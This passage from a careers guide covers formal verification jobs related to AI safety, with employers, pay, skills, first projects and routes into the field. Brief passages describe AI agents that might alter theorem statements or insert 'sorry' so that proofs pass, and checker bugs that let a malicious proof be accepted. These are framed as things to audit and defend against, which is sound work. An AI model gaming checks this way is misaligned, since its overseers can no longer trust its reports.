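&Truth is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as profit. Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company expects a 100-fold speed-up from AI and another 100-fold from its own tools, which together would cut the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4 to about four hours of work. The company gave no benchmark results, so these claims need checking. A candidate could ask to see the largest real program &Truth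 has verified, and how long people spent on the program's specification.

### Amazon, Galois and other established employers

Amazon's cloud business has verified important parts of its own systems for years. One is the authorisation engine, which decides whether to allow each request a customer or employee makes. It runs a billion times a second, so an error in one request in a trillion would occur about 86 times a day. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025) describes how a team spent four years building a new engine, with proofs to ensure that changes did only what the developers intended.

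The company has several kinds of verification job:

- Amazon's *Applied Scientist, Automated Reasoning* (2026), posted on 27 August, is a London post in the group that verifies Amazon's services and customers' applications. Amazon includes AI safety and drone safety among that group's areas.
- Amazon's *Applied Scientist, Agentic Automated Reasoning Group*, from May 2026, is for people in Austin who can combine theorem proving with generative AI to build new verification tools.
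- Amazon's *Senior Applied Scientist (AI)*, also from May, involves building solver-based tools for identity and security systems.

The main strength of these jobs is that the verified code gets used, since Amazon runs it itself. But Amazon can afford to hire someone else if a candidate declines, and its customers' needs determine most of what its scientists prove.

Galois works mainly for outside clients, including governments. On 5 January 2026, it advertised for a research engineer in Portland (*Research Engineer*). Its senior scientists need a doctorate or equivalent experience and lead client-funded research, according to its listing *Principal Scientist*. In December 2025, the company wasn't hiring at that level but expected several openings in early 2027, according to another listing, *Principal Scientist (Future Opportunities)*.

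Galois also studies machine learning. Its post *Formal methods + AI* describes how the company's researchers analysed an automated insulin pump and checked whether neural networks respect known facts about the body. The post notes that meals, exercise and hormones also affect glucose and insulin readings, so tests that cover the full range of the sensors can still miss important situations. Someone at Galois could work on several such problems in a few years, but projects depend on winning contracts, and a contract can end before anyone uses the result.

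Aerospace companies are the natural employers for people who want to verify neural networks that control machines. Collins Aerospace and Boeing have both used formal methods on such networks, and their engineers work on systems where a fault can kill people. The drawbacks are that certification is slow and a fair amount of the work is military. In the US, export rules often limit defence-related jobs to citizens and permanent residents.

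Chipmakers offer steadier work with proof assistants. Arm's *Theorem Proving Engineer* (2026), posted on 28 July, is a job in Austin verifying the parts of a chip that process data. The engineer writes a simplified model of the circuit in C, uses a commercial tool to show that the two are equivalent, then proves in the proof assistant ACL2 that the model meets the specification. The work is excellent training in how separate proofs fit together. This kind of verification protects against wrong results more than against theft or misuse.

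Demand has spread quickly. The trading firm Jane Street thought for 25 years that formal methods cost too much for nearly all its software, but changed its mind when AI agents began writing code. In June 2026, it was advertising for people to start a new team (*Formal Methods Engineer*). The firm controls its own version of the OCaml programming language and has programmers eager to try new tools, so useful methods could spread quickly there. But the direct benefit goes to a trading firm, so the case for impact depends on whether other people can use what the team builds.

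### Nonprofits and universities

The Beneficial AI Foundation works on the plan to replace neural networks with verified code. *AI Safety Research Scientist* (Helia, 2026) advertised a post there on 24 February, working with Max Tegmark either remotely or near MIT. The ideal candidate has a doctorate or extensive experience in formal verification, and the advertised pay is $70,000 to $180,000. The job was still on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* in June, along with a contract for writing Lean proofs at another organisation, Dovetail.

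The Beneficial AI Foundation also hires people from outside the field. In April 2026, it advertised a *Software Engineer* job for very strong Rust programmers who were merely "verification curious", to work with Bryan Parno of the Verus team. A month later, it advertised a *Full-Stack Engineer* job building websites for verification tools, at $35 to $70 an hour.

The top of the foundation's pay range for a research scientist is less than half the bottom of Anthropic's. Ignoring tax, someone who took the Anthropic job and lived on $180,000 could fund another researcher at the foundation with the rest. That makes the foundation job hard to justify on impact alone, unless the foundation is short of good candidates rather than money, or the person thinks working for an AI company does harm. But the foundation has a clear safety aim, and a researcher there can work on ideas that no customer will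 pay for yet.

The Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, started in 2023 with a five-year plan, so applicants may want to ask what comes after 2028. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, is both the nonprofit's chief architect and a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business (interview in Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). Ullrich also kept a role at the nonprofit after joining &Truth. Improving Lean helps everyone whose proofs depend on it, including companies that use proofs to train more capable AI.

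A third nonprofit, Atlas Computing, aims to build a community around AI with provable properties. In 2025 it advertised for a *Formal Verification and AI Research Director* at $180,000 to $230,000, but the post may no longer be open.

Universities employ doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, engineers and professors, who build most neural-network verifiers. These researchers can also publish unflattering findings about companies, as Daniel Kang's group at Illinois did when it audited private AI services. Pay is usually far lower than in industry, and many posts last only a few years. A university group is probably the best place to work on a problem without an obvious buyer, but its members need a plan for someone else to maintain the software after the paper is published.

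### Public bodies and funders

ARIA employs few verification specialists. The page that names Ammann as director of Safeguarded AI lists four people on the programme team, one of them an adviser, although ARIA planned to hire another technical specialist. Most of the work happens at organisations ARIA funds, though its cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. One funded start-up, HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain before building mathematical models of their work. This kind of job gives more practice than most verification jobs in finding out what a specification should contain.

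ARIA's chief executive is Kathleen Fisher, who was the first manager of DARPA's HACMS programme. DARPA also pays outside companies and universities to do most of its research. Its programme managers usually serve for three to five years. They choose the problems and can stop projects that aren't working. They can influence many careers besides their own, but the job suits people who already know the field well, and the agency's purpose is military.

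The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests AI models and funds research on making them safe. Someone with verification skills could help it judge a developer's claims about isolation or monitoring. The institute is probably a better fit for people who want to test AI systems than for those who want to spend most of their time on proofs.

Private funders have begun to hire specialists too. In August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, was looking for a director to set its formal methods strategy. In its job listing, *Program Director, Formal Methods*, the foundation asks for the equivalent of at least five to ten years in the field and an understanding of the gap between a successful proof and a system people can use. The director would make grants, run short technical projects, and bring researchers together with AI companies, governments and standards bodies.

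This job could have more impact than any other vacancy here, because a good director could fund the specification and adoption work that companies neglect. The director may lack independence, so a candidate should ask whether the director could fund a critical audit of OpenAI and publish the result.

### Deciding which proofs a regulator accepts

Aviation already has rules for proofs about ordinary software. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published the software standard DO-178C in 2011, with a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. A manufacturer can use proofs in place of some tests, but must justify its assumptions and show that its method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as proved when the property might be false. Most of the neural-network verifiers in the 2026 contest made errors, so companies would struggle to justify relying on them without a separate check.

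Rules for machine learning are less settled:

- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It deals with AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.
- SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE have a joint committee that has been writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation.
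- The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. A proof about a network's weights fits the first kind, because it no longer applies once the weights change.

Suppose a manufacturer submits a proof that its collision-avoidance network always turns away from an aircraft less than 2,750 metres ahead. A specialist at the regulator has to decide whether that distance is right, whether the proof covers every speed and angle the aircraft will meet, and whether the onboard computer rounds numbers as assumed in the verification. The specialist must also check what happens at exactly 2,750 metres, where Boeing's network failed. Someone who has never written a proof could easily miss the weak points, even though the review doesn't require writing one.

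Computer security has its own scheme, the Common Criteria, in which independent laboratories evaluate products. Its highest level, EAL7, requires a formally verified design. This is closer to the needs of an AI data centre, though an evaluator would still have to check that the certified product is the one that protects the weights. Researchers at organisations such as RAND and IAPS can propose what governments should require for AI infrastructure.

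Regulators, manufacturers and testing laboratories all employ people for certification work, and most members of standards committees represent their employers. One clear rule can affect a whole industry, and few verification specialists want to spend their time in committees, so a good specialist who does may be hard to replace. The work requires patience. DO-178C came out 19 years after the version before it, and a rule that takes that long could easily come too late for the AI systems it was meant for.

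### The advertised jobs compared

Each date is when an employer posted the job or when the job was known to be open. A dash means that no figure or requirement is available.

| Employer and role | Date in 2026 | What the person works on | Experience | Annual pay (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Security Labs Engineer | June | Security of AI models and computing clusters | Depth in a field such as formal methods | 405,000–485,000 |
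| Theorem, four vacancies | May | Verification of AI-written software | New graduates; 3+ years for two posts | 150,000–500,000 |
| Harmonic, Formal Verification Engineer | 14 August; open 23 November | Customers' software and chips | Degree or equivalent; a proof assistant | — |
| Harmonic's *Research Engineer* | June | AI that finds proofs | Mid-level | 200,000–450,000 |
| Axiom, technical staff and interns | 24 November | AI for mathematics | — | — |
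| Amazon, Applied Scientist | May | New verification tools | Theorem proving and related fields | 142,800–193,200 |
| Amazon, Senior Applied Scientist | May | Identity and security systems | — | 167,100–226,100 |
| Galois, Research Engineer | 5 January | Critical systems for clients | — | — |
| Arm, Theorem Proving Engineer | 28 July | Chip designs | — | — |
| Jane Street, Formal Methods Engineer | June | Tools for the firm's programmers | Deep experience of formal methods | 250,000–300,000 plus bonus |
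| Beneficial AI Foundation, Research Scientist | 24 February; open June | Verified code to replace networks | Ideally a doctorate or extensive work | 70,000–180,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, Program Director | August | Funding and strategy | 5–10+ years or equivalent | 300,000–370,000 |

Pay is hard to compare across these jobs because some employers add shares or large bonuses. Several vacancies are more than six months old, so candidates should check that they are still open before preparing an application.

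### Questions to put to an employer

A candidate can start by asking the interviewer what the specification is, and then try to think of a bad program that satisfies it. It is a good sign if the interviewer enjoys this kind of objection. Harmonic's product page has an example based on Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let attackers read a server's memory. An attacker sent a short message but claimed that it was long, and the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever was next in memory, sometimes including secret keys. The example property, "the response is never longer than the request", rules out the original attack, but a server that answers a 16-byte message with 16 bytes of a secret key still satisfies it. A better specification would also require the reply to repeat the sender's message.

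Candidates will also want to find out who reads the specification. Category Labs, which verifies blockchain software, advertised in July 2026 for someone experienced in using AI to write proofs and specifications, and its notice said that people review the top-level specifications by hand. Human review is a good minimum, but it's better if the reviewer didn't write the specification and knows how people will use the system, and better still if outsiders can read it too. BlueRock, for example, has published the specifications and proofs for its NOVA hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

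Few organisations specialise in working out what users need and checking that specifications capture it. In the late-2025 issue of *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, Dougherty argued that someone should fund an organisation to do this, and asked whether anyone was doing so. An employer that gives people time for this offers important and fairly neglected work.

Candidates should also ask what happened the last time a proof failed. A good answer describes a specific bug or an assumption that turned out to be wrong, and explains who decided what to do. If the team changed the specification, someone should be able to say which guarantee users lost and whether anyone told them. It's a bad sign if the company has never had a failed proof, because even seL4's verification exposed many bugs that testing had missed. Candidates should also ask whether a failed proof can delay a release, because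 if it can't, the proofs may mainly serve as marketing.

The hardest question is whether the work speeds up AI capabilities. A proof checker gives reliable feedback on millions of attempts, which makes it useful for training AI. Jane Street lists this among its reasons for interest in formal methods, and Harmonic uses Lean with reinforcement learning to build what it calls "mathematical superintelligence". Dougherty worries that AI that searches over the structure of programs, instead of just generating text, could become extremely powerful before society is ready for it.

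One reply is that frontier companies will train such systems anyway, so one more engineer makes little difference. This is partly right, and ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant for a similar reason. But the same argument would make an engineer's contribution to safety look small, so a candidate should apply it to both the harm and the benefit. A more useful question is who will get the models, training data and proof environments that the job produces. Training a general-purpose prover adds a lot more to what AI can do than specifying the isolation around an AI server, which probably adds little. Many start-ups do both, and a candidate may be able to choose the isolation work, or at least learn before accepting which kind the company needs most.

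## Which skills to learn, and in what order

Nearly all employers want strong programmers, but they differ on what else an applicant should know. Jane Street wants deep experience with formal methods but has "no specific checklist". It accepts backgrounds from proof assistants to property-based testing, and applicants don't need to know OCaml, although the firm programs in its own version of it. The Beneficial AI Foundation is more particular about its research post. It prefers a doctorate or long experience and, according to Helia, wants someone who likes mathematics and machine learning.

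80,000 Hours suggests studying formal verification at university or, for people with a background in computer science, learning it independently, but recommends no particular course or tool. In *AI safety technical research*, its guide to a neighbouring career, it recommends Python, calculus, linear algebra, probability and deep learning, but considers maths much less important than programming and practical machine learning. Verification courses put more weight on maths. The University of Pennsylvania teaches a course from the Software Foundations textbooks and asks students for "mathematical sophistication", significant programming experience and an earlier course in programming languages or compilers.

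The two kinds of advice suit different work. Someone who trains networks can often test an idea by running it, but someone who checks a specification has to reason about inputs nobody has tried.

### The core that every path shares

All four kinds of work need programming, some logic, practice with specifications and one verification tool. A working programmer who studies eight hours a week could spend two or three weeks on property-based testing, a weekend on the first project below, about four months on one tool, and then at least six months on one kind of AI system. These are rough estimates. A complete beginner would first need to learn to program, probably in Python.

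Learners need little logic beyond the exact meanings of "for all", "there exists" and "if … then", and how induction works. The first volume of Software Foundations teaches this using Rocq, so a separate logic course is optional.

Specifications take more practice, and property-based testing is a cheap way to get it. The programmer writes a property as an ordinary function that returns true or false, and a tool such as Hypothesis tries it on many generated inputs. Pierce (2026), in *Properties for the People*, calls writing properties the main challenge, because it requires abstract reasoning and doesn't suit every situation. But Pierce also describes a study of developers at Jane Street, who mostly relied on a few patterns:

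- Comparison: a fast program gives the same answers as a slow, simple one.
- Validity: every output obeys some rule, such as being in order.
- Round trip: decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.
- Two routes to one result: adding a number to a search tree and then listing the contents gives the same list as listing the contents first and then inserting the number.

A good exercise is to write one property of each kind for a program you already know. This can reveal faults in the requirements as well as the code. When engineers at the company Quviq turned a 3,000-page standard for car software into properties, their tests found more than 200 faults, over 100 of them inconsistencies in the standard.

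Beginners shouldn't be discouraged if this feels unnatural. *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods* describes writing good specifications as very hard for outsiders but very easy after some practice. Its author, who teaches workshops, finds that students need a lot of this practice whichever method they use.

Reading specifications is a related skill, and an easier one to learn, according to de Moura, in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*. A useful example comes from Swamy (2026), in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*. Swamy had AI agents write and verify about 50 textbook algorithms in F*, a programming language and proof assistant. One finds the shortest routes through a network of roads whose lengths are never negative. Its specification uses a function for the shortest distance between two places, and the agents proved two facts about that function:

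1. No route is shorter than this distance.
2. If the places are connected, some route has exactly this length.

A function that always returned zero would satisfy the first condition, and one that returned the length of any route, however roundabout, would satisfy the second. Both conditions are needed to define the shortest distance, so a reader who sees "shortest", "largest" or "best" should look for both kinds.

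Swamy's team also noticed that its early proofs covered only what was true if a program finished, so a program that ran forever could still pass verification. A colleague then extended the tool so that the agents could prove the loops end.

In the 40-minute talk *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist*, Wayne (2026) tries to teach three perspectives on a system: the abstract specification behind it, the environment it assumes, and the properties it should and shouldn't have. People usually pick these up over months of using formal methods, so the talk is a good place to start.

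### Choosing a first tool

SRI International arranges the main techniques by effort and by how much of a system's behaviour they cover. Testing comes lowest on both, followed by type checking, static analysis (examining code without running it), model checking and theorem proving. Learners can follow roughly the same order, but they don't need to master every step. After some property-based testing, they can choose a tool that fits the work they want:

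| Tool | Good first choice for | Where to start | Useful background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Learning loop invariants and solver-based proof | Leino's textbook *Program Proofs* | Ordinary programming |
| Verus | Operating systems and security | The Verus online guide | Rust |
| Lean | Mathematics and AI-written proofs | *Functional Programming in Lean*, then *Theorem Proving in Lean* | Programming and some abstract maths |
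| Rocq | Compilers and programming languages | Software Foundations | Programming and some abstract maths |
| TLA+ | Designs in which many computers cooperate | The *Learn TLA+* website | Ordinary programming |

Verus suits Rust programmers because they can write specifications and proofs in Rust, as Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust* explains. Lean also lets people write programs, specifications and proofs in one language, but most programmers have to learn it first. The free online textbook *Proof-oriented Programming in F\** has several chapters on working with AI agents, which are worth reading even for people who choose another tool.

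De Moura, who created Lean, argues that the choice of proof assistant matters more now that AI writes proofs, because people still have to read the theorem statements and good automation lets an AI do in one step what would otherwise take hundreds. He points out that three AI teams used Lean to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for choosing Lean for mathematics, but weaker evidence for choosing it for software. Swamy's agents succeeded in F*, and Milnes used AI in *APAS-VERUS* (2026) to implement 121 variants of textbook algorithms and verify them in Verus. Jane Street's willingness to hire people from many backgrounds also suggests that skills transfer between tools. A learner who can't decide should pick one and stay with it for a few months.

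The case for learning the specification language TLA+ looks weaker than it used to. Its best-known checker does little more than explore every state of a small model. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) explains that engineers could therefore understand the tool without graduate training, and that it used to give them perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort. Now that they can pay an AI company for a decent chance of a full proof, that trade-off looks less attractive.

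TLA+ is still useful for thinking through a design before building it. Brooker (2024) has found great value in using it, and a similar language called P, for cloud designs. Working in TLA+ also doesn't require a doctorate, as Jesse Jiryu Davis, an engineer at the database company MongoDB, describes discovering in Antithesis' *AI makes writing code faster, but shouldn’t it make software better, too?*

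### A first project: reversing a list

F*'s *Getting Started* begins with a function that reverses a list. This is a good first project because it's obvious what the function should do. The project works equally well in Dafny, Lean or Rocq.

1. Write the specification before asking for any code. A natural first attempt is that reversing a list twice gives back the original:

   > rev(rev(l)) = l

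2. Ask an AI agent to write the function and the proof, and to keep running the checker until it accepts them. The textbook's example cost about $0.33 and produced 43 lines.
3. Audit the result. Make sure that the agent didn't change the theorem, and search for commands that accept a claim without proof, such as "Admitted" in Rocq or "sorry" in Lean. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* also recommends proving an example, such as that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1].
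4. Write a wrong program that the specification accepts. Here, a program that returns every list unchanged will do.
5. Strengthen the specification and attack it again.

Most of the learning happens in the last step. Adding the example from step 3 to the specification rules out a program that returns every list unchanged. But a program could still pass by turning [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1] and vice versa, and returning every other list unchanged. It gets the example right, and running it twice gives back the original list.

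A better condition describes what happens when two lists are joined:

> rev(a + b) = rev(b) + rev(a)

where + means putting one list after the other. Both wrong programs fail this condition. But suppose the lists contain whole numbers, and a program reverses the list and also flips every sign, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [−3, −2, −1]. Running it twice restores the original, and it treats joined lists correctly, so it meets both general conditions.

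One more condition stops it:

> rev([x]) = [x]

The rules now exclude every wrong output. Any list with more than one element is a single element joined to a shorter list, so applying the joining rule repeatedly reduces it to single elements, and the new rule determines the output for those. The empty list is two empty lists joined together, so the joining rule requires its reverse to equal two copies of that reverse joined together, which is possible only if the reverse is empty.

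The learner can turn this argument into a machine-checked proof that any function meeting the last two conditions agrees with the tool's own reverse function. The condition from step 1 then follows from the other two, so the learner can drop it from the specification.

The specification still doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that recursively reverses the rest of the list, then copies the result to add the first element at the end, copies about five billion elements in total for a list of 100,000. The version in the F* textbook takes only about 100,000 steps, yet both meet the specification.

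For a second project, the University of Waterloo offers its students topics such as data structures, protocols, compilers and hypervisors, and encourages them to draw on their own research. Someone learning alone should also choose a system they already understand, because they will notice more of what the specification leaves out.

### What each kind of work adds

Work on **network bounds** requires linear algebra, calculus, optimisation and deep learning. The 80,000 Hours guide suggests 3Blue1Brown's videos and MIT's recorded courses for the maths, and recommends learning PyTorch. A common first exercise is to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, which is free online, covers the theory behind linear relaxations. It is demanding, but a newcomer needs only the early chapters. After that, the textbook on neural-network verification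 cited earlier should be readable.

A good test project is to write a verifier that works like SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry in the 2026 contest, and compare the two on the contest's public benchmarks.

Verifying **controllers** requires probability, differential equations and control theory. *Underactuated Robotics*, Russ Tedrake's free MIT textbook, teaches the stability theory that barrier certificates developed from, with exercises in Python. It assumes linear algebra and differential equations, so someone without an engineering or physics degree may need several months of preparation.

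The drone beside the wall makes a good exercise in probability. Suppose a gust has probability p, below one half, and the certificate has the form V(d) = b^(−d). What is the largest b that works? A gust multiplies V by b and a normal move divides it by b, so V never rises in expectation if

> pb + (1 − p)/b ≤ 1

The largest solution is b = (1 − p)/p. If the chance of a gust is 20%, b is 4, the value used earlier. If the chance is 30%, b is 7/3, so a drone that starts four metres from the wall has at most a 3.4% chance of ever crashing. Someone who can derive this without help is ready for papers on supermartingale certificates.

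**Infrastructure** work requires knowledge of operating systems, compilers, computer architecture and security. *Operating Systems: Three Easy Pieces*, by Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau, is a free textbook for people who can already program in C. The University of Pennsylvania's course *CIS 5470* (2025) covers specifications and has labs on LLVM (a widely used set of compiler tools) and random testing. Neither teaches proof, so learners should combine them with Verus or a proof assistant.

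Security training helps people notice what nobody has specified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives a good example from the verified compression library, where no theorems covered the code that reads archive files. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash. A learner can practise by listing the functions in a verified library that no theorem covers, then sending them absurd inputs.

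Infrastructure engineers also need to update proofs as the code changes. Amazon does this for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Slides by de Moura describe a Lean model about a tenth the size of the Rust code, and roughly 100 million random tests each night that compare the two. Amazon doesn't release a version unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. One person can do the same on a small scale by proving a property of a simple model of a program and then testing the program against the model.

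**AI-written proofs** need one proof assistant and a lot of practice in directing and auditing agents. The F* textbook offers three habits for this:

- Set a rubric, which is a fixed standard for judging the result. Ideally this is a theorem statement that the agent can't change.
- Give a template, such as an existing proof in the style you want.
- Audit whatever the rubric doesn't cover, for example by measuring the program's speed.

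*From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (Stoskopf, 2026), a set of lectures for the summer school "Proof assistants and applications", covers the systems that run proof agents. It distinguishes proving an isolated theorem from formalising a whole document, which is closer to real projects. SRI International has also run a Summer School on Formal Techniques, which covers a broader range of tools.

People on this path also need to know how far to trust the checker. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Six days later, Lean fixed a second bug that did affect comparator. An independent checker didn't have this second bug, but it had a different one, so an attacker could have written a proof that passed both. Anyone who accepts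 proofs from untrusted agents should therefore use several up-to-date checkers.

Such attacks are a minor worry for a beginner, though. According to the newsletter Computer Things, prover bugs are far rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. Its example of a more typical failure is a function called "inc" that subtracts one. The function passes a type checker because its type specifies only that it turns one whole number into another.

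### Signs of good and poor fit

The University of Pennsylvania warns its students that the homework gets much harder as the course goes on, and that struggling with the early exercises is "a bad sign". 80,000 Hours says that enjoyment can follow expertise. Both can be right if learners judge themselves by whether they are improving. It is normal to find the first induction proofs strange, but a learner who has done the exercises properly and still finds the tenth proof as baffling as the first has a reason to consider other work.

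Using AI can easily spoil this test. In *Software Foundations*, a course at the University of Illinois, Ringer (2026) acknowledges that AI can solve most of the exercises. Ringer has students work in pairs and strongly discourages using AI early on, then later encourages it only where it helps them learn. The course covers 12 chapters between late August and early December. Someone studying alone for eight hours a week would spend about 120 hours in that time, and should do at least the first six chapters without AI, preferably with a partner.

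The first project measures progress more directly. After finishing it, a learner can write a specification for another function and then ten incorrect programs, some with subtle errors. The first version of the specification will probably accept several of them. If the learner can explain each loophole and the next specification accepts fewer, that is a good sign. Enjoying the search for loopholes is an even better sign, since auditors do this all day.

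Accepting every proof that passes the checker without being able to say what the proof rules out is a worrying sign. Someone who still does this after a month or two of practice may be a danger in a job that consists of catching such mistakes. Impatience with small details is also a bad sign. Writing proofs slowly matters less than it used to.

Someone who dislikes proof assistants such as Rocq but enjoys finding flaws in designs might still do well in the field, using TLA+ or property-based testing. For network verification, 80,000 Hours reports a rough test from Google DeepMind, which would probably interview a research engineer who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Because that test takes so long, it makes sense to try the basic verifier first.

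### How much proof-writing to learn

The F* textbook raises the question of whether proof skills will be needed at all in the future. This is a fair question, because Swamy wrote none of the specifications, code or proofs in his project, yet the agents produced more than 100,000 lines within about a month. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that in another project, on a well-known puzzle about simple computers, an AI model proved 258 of 260 lemmas automatically. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes larger programs, including a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

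The agents in Swamy's project wrote their first 10,000 lines very quickly. Swamy spent most of the month reviewing what they had proved and asking for better specifications. About 5,000 lines of specification still needed an expert's audit, which would take 50 hours at 100 lines an hour. Swamy also needed to know what a good specification looks like, so the project isn't evidence that a beginner could have done the same.

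Practitioners disagree about how much help AI needs with proofs. In June 2026, Jane Street said that models still needed human guidance on complex proofs, though they could do much of the drudgery. In August, *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy et al., 2026) reported that an expert who supplies a key invariant can get "unprecedented leverage" from agents. These observations may already be dated, since Claude completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely autonomously in September. Learning to write proofs only because AI is still bad at some of them is a poor bet.

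Ringer gives a more durable reason for teaching the skill: people need expertise to use AI tools and evaluate their results critically. This is a teacher's judgement, not an experimental result, but it fits the reversal project. A learner who has struggled with an induction proof knows why the joining rule matters and can see what it fails to exclude. Kleppmann similarly expects reading and writing specifications to still require expertise and careful thought. Pierce says AI tools can help with specifications but shouldn't write them "all by themselves".

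In an experiment published by Tweag (2026), a specialist with a doctorate in formal proof found AI's ability to write proofs very promising, but wasn't convinced that having AI generate code to fit a tight specification is a good or efficient way to program. The author admits that this was one small project, but it is still a reason to learn ordinary testing and software engineering alongside proof, because many employers will use both.

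It is probably worth learning to prove simple facts by induction, to find a loop invariant, and to tell whether a proof fails because the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or the AI tried a bad approach. A semester should be enough. After that, a year studying operating systems, control theory or security would be more useful than a year getting faster at writing proof scripts, because people need to know the subject to notice a missing requirement. People who want to build proof assistants or verifiers are the main exception, because they need to understand in detail how proofs work and why a checker should accept them.

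## How people get into the field

Employers hire people from many backgrounds, so the best way in depends mainly on what someone can already do and how long they can manage on little pay. 80,000 Hours' *Expert on formal verification* suggests a degree or self-study but offers little other guidance. The organisation's guide to AI safety research is far more detailed. It is mostly for people who want to train and test neural networks, but much of its advice on doctorates and on testing one's fit also applies to verification.

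The table gives a rough comparison of five routes, which people often combine.

| Route | Who it suits | Time | Cost | Selectivity | Ease of changing course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | People who want to lead research or invent new methods | 4–6 years, often after 1–2 years of preparation | Years of low pay | High at leading groups | Leaving is easy, but changing topic depends on the supervisor |
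| Job in verification or security | Strong programmers who need an income | Months, for someone already qualified | Little | High for specialist posts, lower for general security | Easy, since other employers want the same skills |
| Independent study with published work | Self-directed people who know some computer science | 6–12 months part-time | Evenings, or lost income | None at first, but employers still judge the result | Very easy |
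| Research fellowship | People who can already finish a small project | 3–4 months | Often paid, sometimes not | High for full-time places | Easy, but the fellow soon needs another post |
| Move from machine learning or mathematics | Researchers with a skill the field lacks | A few months to a year | Some loss of seniority | Depends on earlier work | Fairly easy, since the old field remains open |

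### Cheap tests of fit

80,000 Hours recommends trying the first steps of the work and asking people in the field for an honest opinion. It cites a test from a hiring manager at Anthropic, who would immediately interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. For more theoretical research, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and about as long trying to come up with new ideas on it.

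In verification, a good equivalent of both tests is looking for a loophole in a published specification. There is plenty of material, since Anthropic has invited outsiders to check the specifications from its project on 123 libraries. Finding a real loophole is useful evidence that the work suits someone, while being bored after two evenings suggests that it doesn't.

80,000 Hours also advises people to get feedback before spending more than about 100 hours replicating research papers, if necessary by writing to an organisation where they would like to work. This advice is even better for proofs, because a correct proof can still be useless.

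### When a doctorate makes sense

According to 80,000 Hours, the main benefit of a doctorate is practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. A doctorate is therefore almost the default for research leads, who propose projects and direct a team. Contributors, who carry out the research, often don't need one, and some later become leads. In an older guide, *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave similarly says that people usually learn to direct research or build theory by working with experienced researchers in a doctoral programme or an industrial lab.

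A doctorate makes sense for someone who wants to invent a new kind of certificate for learned controllers, but someone who wants to verify an inference server would probably learn more by working on one.

80,000 Hours thinks applicants to a top-20 doctoral programme in machine learning probably need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Many spend a year or two as a research assistant to get the papers and references, so the whole route into the field takes five to eight years. Verification groups are often in programming-languages or security departments and may look for different things, so applicants are better off asking them directly.

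A supervisor affects how much a student learns and how pleasant their years of study are. 80,000 Hours suggests asking current and former students frank questions. In this field, it is also worth asking them who uses the group's tools and whether anyone has changed topic halfway through.

### Starting with a job, or studying alone

Programmers who work in security or infrastructure get paid to learn what goes wrong in real systems, which they need to know to write specifications. The job doesn't have to involve proofs at first. They can write properties for a component their team already maintains, test them, and then try to prove the most important one.

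People who already work in verification may not need to change employers. According to *Eric McCarthy*, a Kestrel Institute staff biography, McCarthy wants the software that AI models run on to be verified as soon as possible, to prevent theft and stop models from copying themselves elsewhere. McCarthy works towards this with ACL2, the proof assistant that Arm uses for chips, and has improved a server that connects AI agents to ACL2.

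Independent study is the easiest route to start, but probably also the one people most easily give up. 80,000 Hours thinks it suits some people well, but that many struggle without the structure and mentoring other routes provide. A career handout that reprints part of Gleave's guide is more encouraging, calling machine learning and alignment "unusually meritocratic" because skilled people can succeed there without credentials. These views are compatible, because employers can only recognise skill that applicants have found a way to show, and published work shows it best when a stranger can check it quickly.

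### Moving from a neighbouring field

80,000 Hours knows of outstanding people from other quantitative fields who switched to AI safety, in some cases within a year. Learning a verification tool can take even less time. Symbolic Software (2026) quotes one of its summer interns, Hossein Hafezi, who began a project in Lean with "zero knowledge of Lean and formal methods". The project was to rewrite a program that calculates how secure certain cryptographic systems are. Hafezi was already a doctoral student in applied cryptography, which probably mattered more for this project than knowing Lean.

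Mathematicians can usually read a theorem but may not know which theorem an engineer needs. One solution is to join a project that already has a practical goal. On the page *AI evaluation*, a postdoctoral researcher at Sorbonne University describes finishing a doctorate in pure mathematics in 2025 and then taking a post funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The researcher now works on zero-knowledge verification of AI training, which uses cryptography to prove facts about a training run without revealing its private details. This is closer to FlashProve than to a proof about a program, but it requires the same comfort with exact definitions.

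Machine-learning researchers already understand the systems that need protecting, but they may find it harder to accept that a property can hold in 99.9% of tests and still be unproved.

### Fellowships that accept verification work

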